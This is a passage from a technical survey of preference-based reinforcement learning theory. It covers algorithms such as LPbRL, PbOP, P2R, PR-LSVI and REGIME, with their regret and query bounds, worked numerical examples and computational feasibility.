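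*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) criticizes the algorithms for depending on a black-box dueling routine whose guarantee holds only under SST and STI. This is partly right. The general theorems need only Assumption 1 and a correct dueling algorithm, but every concrete bound in the table's PPS and PEPS rows uses SST, and Corollary 8 also uses STI. An appendix to Xu et al. removes the need for STI with a two-phase version that estimates how reachable each state is before any duel begins and sets the accuracies accordingly. *Dueling RL* also points out that nobody has shown the sample complexity to be optimal, and the gaps in the table support this.

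### Experiments on two small problems

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid from the upper left corner to the lower right, moving only right or down. Three random squares carry a hidden reward of 1/3 each, and the best total is 2/3. The second is a randomly generated MDP with 20 states and 5 steps, the same size as in the worked figures above. A Bradley-Terry judge compared trajectories at two noise levels, set by a constant $c$ that divides the reward gap. At $c = 0.001$ the judge almost always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward, but at $c = 1$ it prefers a grid path with the best total to one with no reward only 66% of the time.

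Xu and colleagues compared PEPS with DPS and Every-visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), a 2013 method that uses preferences to simulate a $Q$-function and explores by taking random actions some of the time. They ran each experiment 32 times, and PEPS did better than both methods on both tasks. On the grid with the near-perfect judge, PEPS almost always found the best policy, while at $c=1$ the results of all three methods varied a lot. On the random MDP, PEPS led by more than two standard deviations. EPMC hardly improved as its budget grew, which Novoseller and colleagues had also observed. PEPS deliberately sends the agent to each state, whereas Xu and colleagues think DPS and EPMC explored almost at random because both need a good estimate of the $Q$-function before they can explore well.

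PEPS still outperformed the other methods on both tasks with an infallible judge, even though Assumption 1 can fail when transitions are random and answers are perfect. With a very noisy linear judge, who prefers the best path on the grid to a worthless one only 50.7% of the time, PEPS did no better than the others on the grid but still outperformed them on the random MDP.

These results provide little evidence about the theorems. The budget was between 2 and 8 episodes per non-terminal state, so at most 160 episodes and 80 comparisons on the random MDP, compared with the 200,000 in the bound. The experiments also modified PEPS, using Q-learning on the artificial reward in place of EULER and holding a duel at whatever state the agent reached instead of waiting for the target. The comparison with DPS is a little uneven too. Xu and colleagues searched 108 combinations of learning rates, confidence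 bounds and exploration rates for PEPS, but ran DPS and EPMC on default settings. DPS also aims for low regret during learning, whereas the experiments scored only the final policy. The lead on the random MDP is large enough that purposeful exploration probably accounts for much of it, but these runs don't show how much.

### What a table of states leaves out

PPS and PEPS are tabular, so nothing they learn in one state carries over to another. DPS shares a little more information between state-action pairs, because one comparison informs the estimates for every pair on which the two trajectories differ. But it also keeps a separate reward for each pair, so a pair that no trajectory has visited stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

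With 20 states this is tolerable. A robot whose situation takes 30 yes-or-no features to describe has about a billion states, and at 10,000 comparisons per state PPS would need ten trillion comparisons. Most of those states would never occur twice, so PPS couldn't run duels that have to revisit the same state thousands of times. Chen and colleagues' main criticism of the early theory is that its bounds grow polynomially with the number of states and actions, and that its algorithms can fail when the state space is very large.

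A better tabular algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because the lower bound of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ also grows with the number of states for any learner that treats them as unrelated. Doing better requires assuming that similar states have similar rewards and transitions, as function approximation does. Xu and colleagues leave the non-tabular case to future work, along with finite-time regret bounds and preferences that satisfy Assumption 1 only approximately.

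## Regret bounds by optimism, 2021 to 2024

The papers that followed Xu and colleagues' let the learner generalize across states, first through a list of features and then through a general class of functions. Most of the algorithms in these papers explore by optimism, which means acting on the most favourable hypothesis that the data still allow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an optimistic learner runs the policy whose value could be highest given the data. A learner that sees only comparisons has to choose two policies, and its two favourites may be so alike that it learns nothing useful from comparing them.

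### A hidden weight for every feature

Pacchiano and colleagues describe each trajectory $\tau$ by a vector $\phi(\tau)$ of $d$ known numbers. For a cleaning robot these could be the time taken, the number of objects put away and the number broken. The judge weights the features by an unknown vector $w^\star$ and compares trajectories by Bradley-Terry:

$$\Pr[\tau_1 \succ \tau_2] = \sigma\big(w^\star \cdot (\phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2))\big).$$

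The preference model now has $d$ unknown parameters, regardless of the number of states. The features may also describe a whole trajectory, such as whether the robot entered the same room twice. The reward then isn't a sum of per-step rewards, and the best action can depend on the full history, so the learner searches over history-dependent policies.

After each comparison, the learner refits the weights by maximum likelihood and builds a confidence set around the estimate $\hat w$, an ellipsoid that contains $w^\star$ with high probability. The matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ determines the ellipsoid's shape. It is the counterpart of $M$ in DPS, but $x_i$ is now the feature difference in comparison $i$. The uncertainty about a new difference $x$ is $\|x\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}$, which is large in directions that past comparisons have covered little.

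Suppose there are two features, speed and care, and the learner knows nothing yet, so $V$ is the identity matrix. Policy B exceeds policy A by 0.01 on both features. B wins 50.5% of the time if the judge's weights are $(1,1)$ and 49.5% if they are $(-1,-1)$, so telling these judges apart takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons. Policy C exceeds A by 1 on both features. It wins 88% of the time with the first judge and 12% with the second, so a handful of comparisons are enough. Measured with $V$, the uncertainty in the direction $(1,1)$ starts at 1.41. One comparison of A with C lowers it to 0.82, whereas one comparison of A with B leaves it at 1.41.

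Neither comparison shows how the judge weighs speed against care. The uncertainty in the direction $(1,-1)$ is still 1.41, so the next pair should be a fast, careless policy and a slow, careful one.

Maximising the difference alone would be expensive, because the learner would keep running terrible policies to see how badly they lose. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, LPbRL, first narrows the field. Writing $\phi(\pi)$ for the average features of policy $\pi$, it keeps the candidates

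$$\Pi_t = \big\{\pi : (\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'))\cdot \hat w + \gamma\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{V^{-1}} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } \pi'\big\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the radius of the confidence set. A policy stays in as long as, for each rival, the most favourable weights put it level or ahead. LPbRL then runs the two candidates with the largest $\|\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2)\|_{V^{-1}}$ and asks the judge to compare the trajectories.

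The regret bound follows from these two choices. The best policy $\pi^\star$ is a candidate with high probability. Any other candidate $\pi$ trails it by at most $\gamma\|\phi(\pi^\star)-\phi(\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}$ on the estimated weights, and the error in the estimate adds at most the same amount again. Since LPbRL picks the most uncertain pair, the distance between $\pi^\star$ and either chosen policy is no larger than the distance between the two chosen policies. Each round therefore costs at most

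$$2\gamma\,\|\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2)\|_{V^{-1}},$$

and an expensive round is one in which the learner finds out a lot. In $d$ dimensions it can't be very uncertain for long, and these uncertainties add up to about $\sqrt{dT}$ over $T$ rounds. The radius $\gamma$ contributes another $\sqrt d$, so regret is of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ when the learner knows the transition probabilities. Lower bounds for linear bandits also grow as $d\sqrt T$.

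The factor $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve across the possible reward gaps. It is about 5 if the gaps go up to 1, about 150 if they go up to 5, and about 22,000 if they go up to 10. This is again the Bradley-Terry model's exponential dependence on the reward range, and it appears as $\kappa$ in nearly every bound of this period.

With unknown transitions LPbRL counts visits to each state and action, and the table comes back. Regret is then of order

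$$\kappa d\sqrt T + H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdTH} + HS\sqrt{AdTH}.$$

For 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and 10 features, with $\kappa = 5$, the first term, which comes from learning the judge's preferences, is $50\sqrt T$, and the other two add up to about $2{,}100\sqrt T$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Neither version is practical, because searching for the pair takes too much computation. Suppose those 20 states are spread evenly over the 5 steps. A history-dependent policy must then choose an action for each of 279,620 possible histories, and the number of such policies has about 168,000 digits. If the features add up over steps, the learner can ignore histories, but it still has to find the two points farthest apart in a set of average features, and this problem can have many local optima.

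### From features to function classes

Chen and colleagues give up the features and the hidden reward. They assume that the probability $\mathbb T(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ that the judge prefers $\tau_1$ belongs to some known class of functions, and that the transition probabilities belong to another. Either class can be infinite. Their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), has the same skeleton as LPbRL, and they credit Pacchiano and colleagues for the idea of the candidate set. Each episode runs as follows:

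1. Fit the preference function to all past answers by least squares.
2. Fit the transition model, also by least squares.
3. For both, keep every function whose predictions on the past data stay close to those of the best fit. These are the confidence sets.
4. Define a bonus for each pair of trajectories, equal to the largest disagreement about that pair between two preference functions in the confidence set. Define a similar bonus for each state and action from the transition models.
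5. Keep every policy that, with the bonuses added to its estimated win rate, wins at least half the time against every other policy.
6. Among these, run the two policies with the largest expected sum of bonuses, and ask for a comparison.

For the second step, PbOP adapts value-targeted regression, a common method for large state spaces that predicts the average of some function $V$ at the next state rather than the full next state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, $V$ is the learner's current estimate of future reward. PbOP has no reward from which to build that estimate, so for each state and action it uses the function $V$ on which the surviving transition models disagree most. This focuses the regression where the model is most uncertain.

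Chen and colleagues measure regret in win probability: each round costs the margins by which the best policy would beat the two policies played. Over $K$ episodes it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathbb P} H K \log N_{\mathbb P}} + \sqrt{d_{\mathbb T} K \log N_{\mathbb T}}.$$

The covering numbers $N_{\mathbb P}$ and $N_{\mathbb T}$ count the functions needed to approximate every member of each class, and $d_{\mathbb P}$ and $d_{\mathbb T}$ are eluder dimensions. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound.

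For linear classes with $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}$ and $\tilde d_{\mathbb T}$ features, the bound becomes $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}\sqrt{HK} + \tilde d_{\mathbb T}\sqrt K$, and Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}\sqrt K + \tilde d_{\mathbb T}\sqrt K$. The proof takes its hard cases from a problem in which the learner gets one bit, success or failure, after each episode. A preference between two policies can be simulated from these bits by running both policies and choosing the one that succeeded, or tossing a coin if both succeeded or both failed. If the policies succeed 80% and 50% of the time, the first wins 65% of these contests, and in general the win probability is exactly linear in the difference between the success rates. A good preference learner would therefore also solve the one-bit problem, whose difficulty is known. The upper and lower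 bounds still differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the first term, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their upper bound.

### How often a function class can surprise the learner

Everything in these bounds rests on the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It counts how many times in a row the data can surprise a learner that has been paying attention. A point $x_n$ counts as a surprise at scale $\varepsilon$ if the class contains two functions $f$ and $g$ that nearly agree on all earlier points,

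$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i<n}(f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2} \le \varepsilon,$$

but differ by at least $\varepsilon$ at $x_n$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence made up entirely of surprises, at this scale or any coarser one. In a table of 80 unrelated entries every new entry is a surprise, so the dimension is 80. A linear function of $d$ features has a dimension of about $d$, up to a logarithm, because a few well-spread points settle its value everywhere else. For the logistic model the figure is multiplied by the squared ratio of the curve's steepest to its shallowest slope. With reward gaps up to 5 that is a factor of about 1,400, the counterpart of $\kappa$ in LPbRL.

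Optimism works well with this measure because PbOP's regret is large only when its bonuses are large, and its bonuses are large only when the result for the chosen pair could still differ from what earlier data predict. A function class that rarely allows this therefore limits the number of rounds with high regret.

In *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) showed that some function classes with a small eluder dimension are not just linear models with a curve applied to the output, so results like Chen and colleagues' do extend beyond the logistic model. But they also showed that the dimension can be exponentially large for the ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$ that many neural networks use. A single ReLU unit can output zero everywhere except in a small region around one direction. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many such regions, and a learner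 that has tried a million of them and seen only zeros still can't predict the output in the next. So although Chen and colleagues' result formally covers neural networks, the bound may be too large to be informative.

The eluder dimension is also pessimistic. For functions that switch from 0 to 1 at an unknown one of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues give an eluder dimension of 1,000, because each value can be a surprise when the positions are presented in order. A learner that chose its own points could find the switch by binary search in about ten questions, if the answers were reliable. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, similarly remarks that one can do better on the ReLU unit than its eluder dimension suggests, but only with a different algorithm.

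### Buying rewards with comparisons

Wang and colleagues thought much of this special machinery unnecessary. Their Preference-to-Reward interface, P2R, sits between the judge and an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. It gets its rewards from repeated comparisons with a fixed trajectory $\tau_0$, and it saves on questions as follows:

1. The algorithm asks for the reward of $\tau$.
2. P2R looks at every reward function that still fits the measurements so far. If they all agree, within a tolerance, on how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$, it returns that number and doesn't trouble the judge.
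3. Otherwise it has the judge compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times, returns the result, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The third step happens only when $\tau$ is a surprise, so the eluder dimension $d$ of the reward class limits how often it occurs. Each time costs $m \approx d/(\alpha^2 g^2)$ questions, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve and $g$ is the reward error that the algorithm can tolerate. The total is of order

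$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}\ \text{questions}.$$

P2R explores using a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it needs as many episodes as that algorithm would need if the reward were visible. Fitting a whole reward model beforehand, as in the InstructGPT pipeline, wouldn't offer the same guarantee without good data to start from, because collecting that data is an exploration problem at least as hard as the original one.

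Wang and colleagues emphasise that their bound on the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of episodes. This can mislead, because the bound can still be much larger than the number of episodes. In a tabular problem where the judge compares single state-action pairs, their bounds are $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ questions. With 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first formula gives a million episodes, or 5 million steps. The slope of the logistic curve never exceeds $1/4$, so the second gives at least 256 million questions, about 50 for every step. P2R measures each of the 80 state-action pairs at most once, but each measurement must be very precise and so takes many questions. These are upper bounds without constants, and careful statistics could surely reduce them. Still, P2R improves on asking about everything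 only when the reward is much simpler than the environment.

The slope is the main problem in long tasks. If total rewards range up to 10, $1/\alpha^2$ is nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a slope measured near the trajectories actually compared could replace the worst-case slope.

They also adapt an optimistic algorithm directly instead of wrapping one. P-OMLE keeps every combination of reward function and transition model whose likelihood is close to the highest, and runs the policy that looks best, relative to $\tau_0$, under the most favourable combination. The number of questions grows in proportion to $d$, rather than $d^3$ as for P2R with the corresponding algorithm, but it also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn. P-OMLE compares one new trajectory per round with the same $\tau_0$, so it doesn't have to search for a pair of policies, though it does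 have to optimise over policies and models together.

Both groups also let the judge see more than two trajectories at once. When the judge compares every pair among $n$ trajectories, Chen and colleagues' bound for the preference part improves by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for the same number of trajectories. Wang and colleagues get a reduction proportional to the size of the ranking, but they distrust it because it depends on showing a judge many copies of the same two items and treating the resulting order as many independent answers.

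### When no reward explains the answers

All of this work except PbOP assumes a hidden reward, so it can't accommodate a judge with circular preferences. Such a judge need not be irrational, because a majority's preferences can be circular even when each user's are consistent. Suppose three users rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a language model that serves all three has no single best answer.

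Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed the von Neumann winner for such cases. It is a strategy for a game in which two players each submit a policy, a judge compares one trajectory from each, and the player whose trajectory is preferred wins. The strategy must win at least half the time against any opponent. If players may randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, because the game is symmetric. For the three users above, the von Neumann winner gives each answer a third of the time. If some policy beats all others outright, it is the unique von Neumann winner. Adding copies of a policy doesn't affect the von Neumann winner, but it can change which policy has the highest average win rate.

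The von Neumann winner can differ from the policy with the highest reward, even when a reward exists. In Xu and colleagues' example, a long shot, a safe policy and a coin flip form a preference cycle. The winner plays the coin flip 71% of the time, the long shot 24% and the safe policy 5%, for a mean reward of 0.265, compared with 0.3 for the coin flip alone. Wang and colleagues point out that the two notions agree when transitions are deterministic and a reward determines the judge's probabilities. Language models meet the first condition, so for them the choice between the two notions matters only if the judge's probabilities are not determined by a reward.

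Chen and colleagues assume that some policy beats or ties every other. Wang and colleagues observe that this always holds when policies can randomise, so the assumption does not restrict the judge, and PbOP's target is a von Neumann winner.

Wang and colleagues turn the search into a two-player game on two copies of the environment. Each player acts in its own copy, and the judge's answer determines the payoff. If preferences depend only on how an episode ends, two standard learners can play each other, provided they can handle rewards that change between episodes as their opponents improve. After each episode, the winner receives 1 and the loser 0. If both learners have low regret, their average play approaches a von Neumann winner.

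In the tabular case this takes about $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or 20 million in the running example, and each update takes little compute. For linear environments with $d$ features, the bound is $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$. With $d=10$, $H=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $6\times10^{23}$ episodes, so the guarantee is of little practical use even though the computation per episode is efficient. For preferences that depend on whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues return to optimism over all plausible models. Their bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and they make no claim about computing time.

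### A game with a reference policy

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye and colleagues adapt the game to language models, treating a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. Both players pay for straying from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \Pr[\pi_1 \succ \pi_2] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

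The penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the first policy and strictly convex in the second, so the equilibrium is unique, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. Setting the derivative to zero shows what it looks like:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\Pr[y \succ \pi^\star \mid x]/\beta\big).$$

A response gains probability according to how often it beats the equilibrium policy's own responses.

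Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the judge prefers the first 75% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The first response's win rate against any mixture of the two is 0.25 higher than the second's, so its equilibrium odds are $e^{0.25/\beta} = e^{2.5}$, and the equilibrium policy gives it 92% of the time. The policy that maximises the usual objective of reward minus KL, with the Bradley-Terry reward gap of 1.1 and the same $\beta$, would give it 99.998% of the time. The regularised game therefore does not quite generalise reward-based RLHF, even though its preference model is more general. Ye and colleagues note that replacing the win probability with its log-odds would recover the usual objective under Bradley-Terry.

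Their online algorithm has two players. The main agent fits a preference model to all the labeled pairs so far and plays that model's equilibrium policy, with no exploration bonus. The second player, which they call the enhancer, looks for the policy whose comparison with the main agent's policy is most uncertain given the data. In each round, the two policies answer a large batch of $m$ prompts, the judge labels the pairs, and both players update. Let $d$ be the eluder coefficient, which is related to the eluder dimension. After about $2d$ rounds with $m$ proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, at least one of the main agent's policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium value against every opponent. The theorem doesn't identify which one, so the algorithm chooses with a validation set. Updating only about $2d$ times is an advantage for large models, whereas the algorithms of Wang and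 colleagues and of Chen and colleagues update after every episode.

In practice, Ye and colleagues ran a different algorithm. They trained the main agent to approximate the equilibrium using self-play IPO, a loss on preference pairs related to DPO. Their enhancer was the best of four responses sampled from the main agent. Under a Bradley-Terry judge, picking the best of four moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.64, so the enhancer stays close to the main agent. It favours responses the judge prefers and does not estimate uncertainty.

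After three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the online version beat a model trained by offline IPO in 78% of comparisons, while offline DPO beat the same model in 41%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the online version had a win rate of 17.7%, against 9.4% for offline IPO. The AlpacaEval result is more convincing, because the judge behind the 78% figure also labelled the training pairs. Both improvements could come from fresh labels and better responses in the training pairs, and neither comparison tests the theorem's enhancer.

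The experiments also give evidence on whether a general preference model is worth having. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same data, Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model that reads both responses before choosing. The preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning pairs and the reward model on 87.8%, with little difference on the other categories. But this may be because a wrong proof is easier to spot when two are read side by side, rather than because preferences are circular. Ye and colleagues also cite the 70% accuracy of typical reward models as a sign that Bradley-Terry fits badly, but noise in the labels would explain that figure about as well, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 70% of the time.

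### Which steps someone could actually run

Xie and colleagues' criticism that these algorithms are infeasible is true of only some of them. Each algorithm assumes an oracle, a subroutine that solves some optimisation problem exactly, but the oracles are of very different kinds.

| Algorithm | What the oracle has to find | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| LPbRL (Pacchiano and colleagues) | The two candidate policies that differ most, among all history-dependent policies | Short lists of policies |
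| PbOP (Chen and colleagues) | The same, with bonuses that are themselves maxima over function classes | Short lists of policies and simple classes |
| P2R (Wang and colleagues) | Whether two surviving reward functions disagree about a trajectory | Tables and linear rewards; approximately for neural networks |
| P-OMLE (Wang and colleagues) | The best policy under the most favourable surviving model | Very small problems |
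| Two learners playing each other (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing beyond a standard algorithm's update | Tables and linear environments, if only the final state matters |
| Main agent and enhancer (Ye and colleagues) | An equilibrium policy, and the policy most uncertain against it | The first approximately; heuristics for the second |

The criticism of PbOP is fair, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They attribute it to feedback on whole trajectories, which rules out working backwards one step at a time. LPbRL has the same problem, although Xie and colleagues criticize it only for being linear.

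In Wang and colleagues' paper, only the versions for rich environments are infeasible, because the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm is itself optimistic over a large class of models. P2R with a tabular algorithm is efficient, and so are the two learners in the kitchen example. With a linear reward, checking for disagreement is a convex problem that standard software can solve. With a neural network, one can train several reward models and see whether they differ, which follows the same idea without the guarantee. Christiano and colleagues did something close to this in 2017 to choose their queries.

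Of Ye and colleagues' two oracles, the first is easier to implement than the second, the enhancer. Munos and colleagues study the first in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for a preference model that is already known. Their method approaches the regularised equilibrium at a rate of $8/(\beta^2 t)$ in KL divergence after $t$ updates. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates, each of which adjusts the probability of every possible response. A neural network can only approximate such an update, but it can do so by gradient descent on sampled responses, as self-play IPO does. To score a single policy, the enhancer needs the preference function that disagrees most with the current fit while still matching the past data, and it must then maximise that score over policies. For this oracle, Xie and colleagues are right that the experiments replace the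 theory's exploration step with something else.

Assuming an oracle is reasonable when a practical one already exists. Two of Dudík and colleagues' algorithms call a routine that trains a classifier, a standard task in machine learning, and their running time then grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. None of the optimistic searches over pairs of policies has an equally practical routine. Posterior sampling, as in DPS, is one way to avoid these searches, since it requires solving only an ordinary planning problem in each round.

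## Cheaper computation and fewer labels, 2023 to 2025

LPbRL and PbOP search for the pair of candidate policies that past comparisons distinguish least. They can't use the usual method of planning backwards one step at a time, because the uncertainty about a trajectory isn't the sum of the uncertainties about its steps. Suppose the first step of a trajectory adds 1 to some feature and the second subtracts 1. Comparing this trajectory with one that leaves the feature at zero reveals nothing about the feature's weight, although either step alone would have. How informative the second step is depends on the first, so a planner can't choose the last step before the earlier ones.

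### Noise in place of a confidence set

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, avoid the search by adding random noise to the learner's estimates. Their main algorithm, PR-LSVI, is for linear MDPs, in which $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$ determine both the rewards and the transitions:

$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta^\star, \qquad P(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s').$$

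The average value of the next state is then also linear in the features, so the learner can estimate it by regression instead of keeping a table. (A tabular problem is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.) Each episode runs as follows:

1. Fit the reward weights $\hat\theta$ to all past answers by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw noisy weights $\bar\theta$ from a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}$. The matrix $\Sigma$ plays the role of $V$ in LPbRL and grows with each labelled pair.
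3. Work backwards from the last step, fitting the value of the next state by least squares and adding noise to that fit as well. Where the data on a state-action pair are too thin, use the largest reward that the remaining steps could bring.
4. Run the best policy for these noisy values, and also the policy from the previous episode, for one trajectory each.
5. Decide whether the pair is worth a question to the judge.

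The covariance measures uncertainty about whole trajectories, but the noisy weights still give every step a reward, $\phi(s,a)\cdot\bar\theta$, so backward planning works again. The noise is largest in the directions that comparisons have covered least, so the learner sometimes tries neglected options, as DPS does. The proof requires the noisy values to be optimistic only with some constant probability in each episode, whereas LPbRL and PbOP enforce optimism in every round.

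Christiano and colleagues compared trajectories from the same policy, but Wu and Sun point out that these become nearly identical as the policy becomes deterministic. Using an older policy as the opponent in step 4 makes the trajectories differ more. This adds no new term to the analysis, because the opponent's regret is the main policy's regret shifted by one episode.

Every step of PR-LSVI takes polynomial time with a Bradley-Terry judge and a finite number of actions. Wu and Sun describe it as the first algorithm to combine polynomial running time with sublinear worst-case regret when learning from preferences, even in the tabular setting. P2R with a tabular algorithm is also efficient, but its guarantee covers the final policy rather than regret.

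### When a comparison is worth asking for

To decide whether to ask, PR-LSVI imagines two draws $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ of the noisy weights and measures how much they disagree about the pair. Writing $x$ for the difference between the two trajectories' features, it asks the judge only if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|x\cdot(\theta_0-\theta_1)\big| > \varepsilon.$$

For normal noise, the left side equals $\tfrac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\sigma\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, or about $1.13\,\sigma\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. This is LPbRL's measure of uncertainty, computed for one pair the learner already has rather than maximised over all pairs of policies.

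With $\sigma = 1$, $\Sigma = I$ at the start, and a pair of trajectories that differ by 1 in a single feature, the disagreement is 1.13 before any labels and $1.13/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ labels on such pairs. The learner stops requesting labels after 20 if $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and after 81 if $\varepsilon = 0.125$, so halving the threshold requires about four times as many labels. The rule depends on uncertainty about the reward, so the learner does not request a label for a pair whose rewards are known to be equal, even though the judge would be equally likely to choose either trajectory.

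Over $T$ episodes, leaving out logarithms, PR-LSVI guarantees

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \varepsilon T\sqrt d + d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt T + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3, \qquad \text{queries} \lesssim \frac{d^4\gamma^4}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2}$ and $B$ bounds the length of $\theta^\star$. The threshold $\varepsilon$ appears in both bounds, and it lets the designer trade reward for labels. Setting $\varepsilon = T^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ at most $\tfrac12$, gives regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$ and queries of order $T^{2\beta}$. Over a million episodes, and counting only the dependence on $T$, a regret of 1,000 takes a label in every episode. A learner that can accept a regret of about 32,000, or 0.03 per episode, needs on the order of 1,000 labels.

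No algorithm can improve this trade-off between regret and queries in general. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 for contextual dueling bandits, a special case of this setting. For any learner with regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$, some problem requires on the order of $T^{2\beta}$ queries. This is a worst-case bound, and a good query rule can save many more queries on easier problems.

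The other factors in the bound are impractically large. With 10 features, 5 steps and total rewards of up to 5 (so that $\kappa \approx 150$ and $B = 5$), the term without $T$ comes to about $5\times10^{15}$. Two policies can together lose at most 10 per episode, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for the first $5\times10^{14}$ episodes. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose, and they present their contribution as mainly theoretical. The method's running time and query rule are realistic, but the bound doesn't predict how either would perform at a realistic scale.

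### Posterior sampling beyond linear models

For nonlinear rewards and transitions, Wu and Sun propose a second algorithm, PbTS. Like DPS, it plans for a random draw of rewards and transitions from its posterior, but it draws only once per round and compares a trajectory from the resulting policy with one from the previous round's policy. It queries the judge only if two randomly drawn reward functions differ in their comparison of the pair by more than $\varepsilon$ on average.

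Unlike the asymptotic guarantee for DPS, the one for PbTS holds for every $T$:

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \lesssim \varepsilon T + H^2 d_P\sqrt{T\,\iota_P} + \kappa\, d_R\sqrt{T\,\iota_R}.$$

Here $d_P$ and $d_R$ are the eluder dimensions of the classes of transition models and reward differences, and $\iota_P$ and $\iota_R$ are the logarithms of the sizes of those classes. These eluder dimensions sum absolute disagreements instead of squared ones, so they are never larger than the squared versions. Queries again grow as $T^{2\beta}$ when regret grows as $T^{1-\beta}$. The guarantee is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so it offers less protection than a worst-case bound if the real environment is unlikely under the prior.

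Most of the computation goes into updating the beliefs about rewards and transitions, which cannot be done exactly for neural networks. Wu and Sun point to bootstrapping, which trains several models on resampled data and treats them as draws from the updated beliefs. It has worked well in standard reinforcement learning benchmarks. PbTS also allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, but planning for such rewards is hard even in small tabular problems.

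### Explore first, label once

PR-LSVI reduces the number of questions but still has someone on call throughout, since an answer in one episode affects the policy in the next. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first circulated as *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL*, separate the two activities completely. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four stages:

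1. Explore the environment without any labels, learn a model of its transitions, and use the model to choose $N$ pairs of policies. Run each pair once.
2. Have people label all $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. Fit a linear reward by Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood.
4. Compute the best policy for that reward.

This order is possible because in a linear model the uncertainty depends on which pairs people have compared, not on their answers. REGIME can therefore choose all the pairs in advance. At each step it picks the two policies with the largest $\|\hat\phi(\pi_0)-\hat\phi(\pi_1)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, where $\hat\phi(\pi)$ is the policy's average features under the learned model, and updates $\Sigma$ with their difference without waiting for a label.

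For example, a household robot might have four routines, each described by two features, the number of rooms cleaned and the number of plants watered. $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix.

| Routine | Rooms cleaned | Plants watered |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 2 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

The pairs "both" against "idle" and "clean" against "water" tie for the largest uncertainty, at $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. If REGIME compares "both" with "idle" first, the uncertainty about that pair drops to 0.91, while the uncertainty about "clean" against "water" drops only to 1.87, so REGIME compares that pair next. After the two comparisons, no pair has an uncertainty above 0.88. Repeating "both" against "idle" a thousand times would have left "clean" against "water" at 1.79, because these comparisons measure only the combined value of the two chores.

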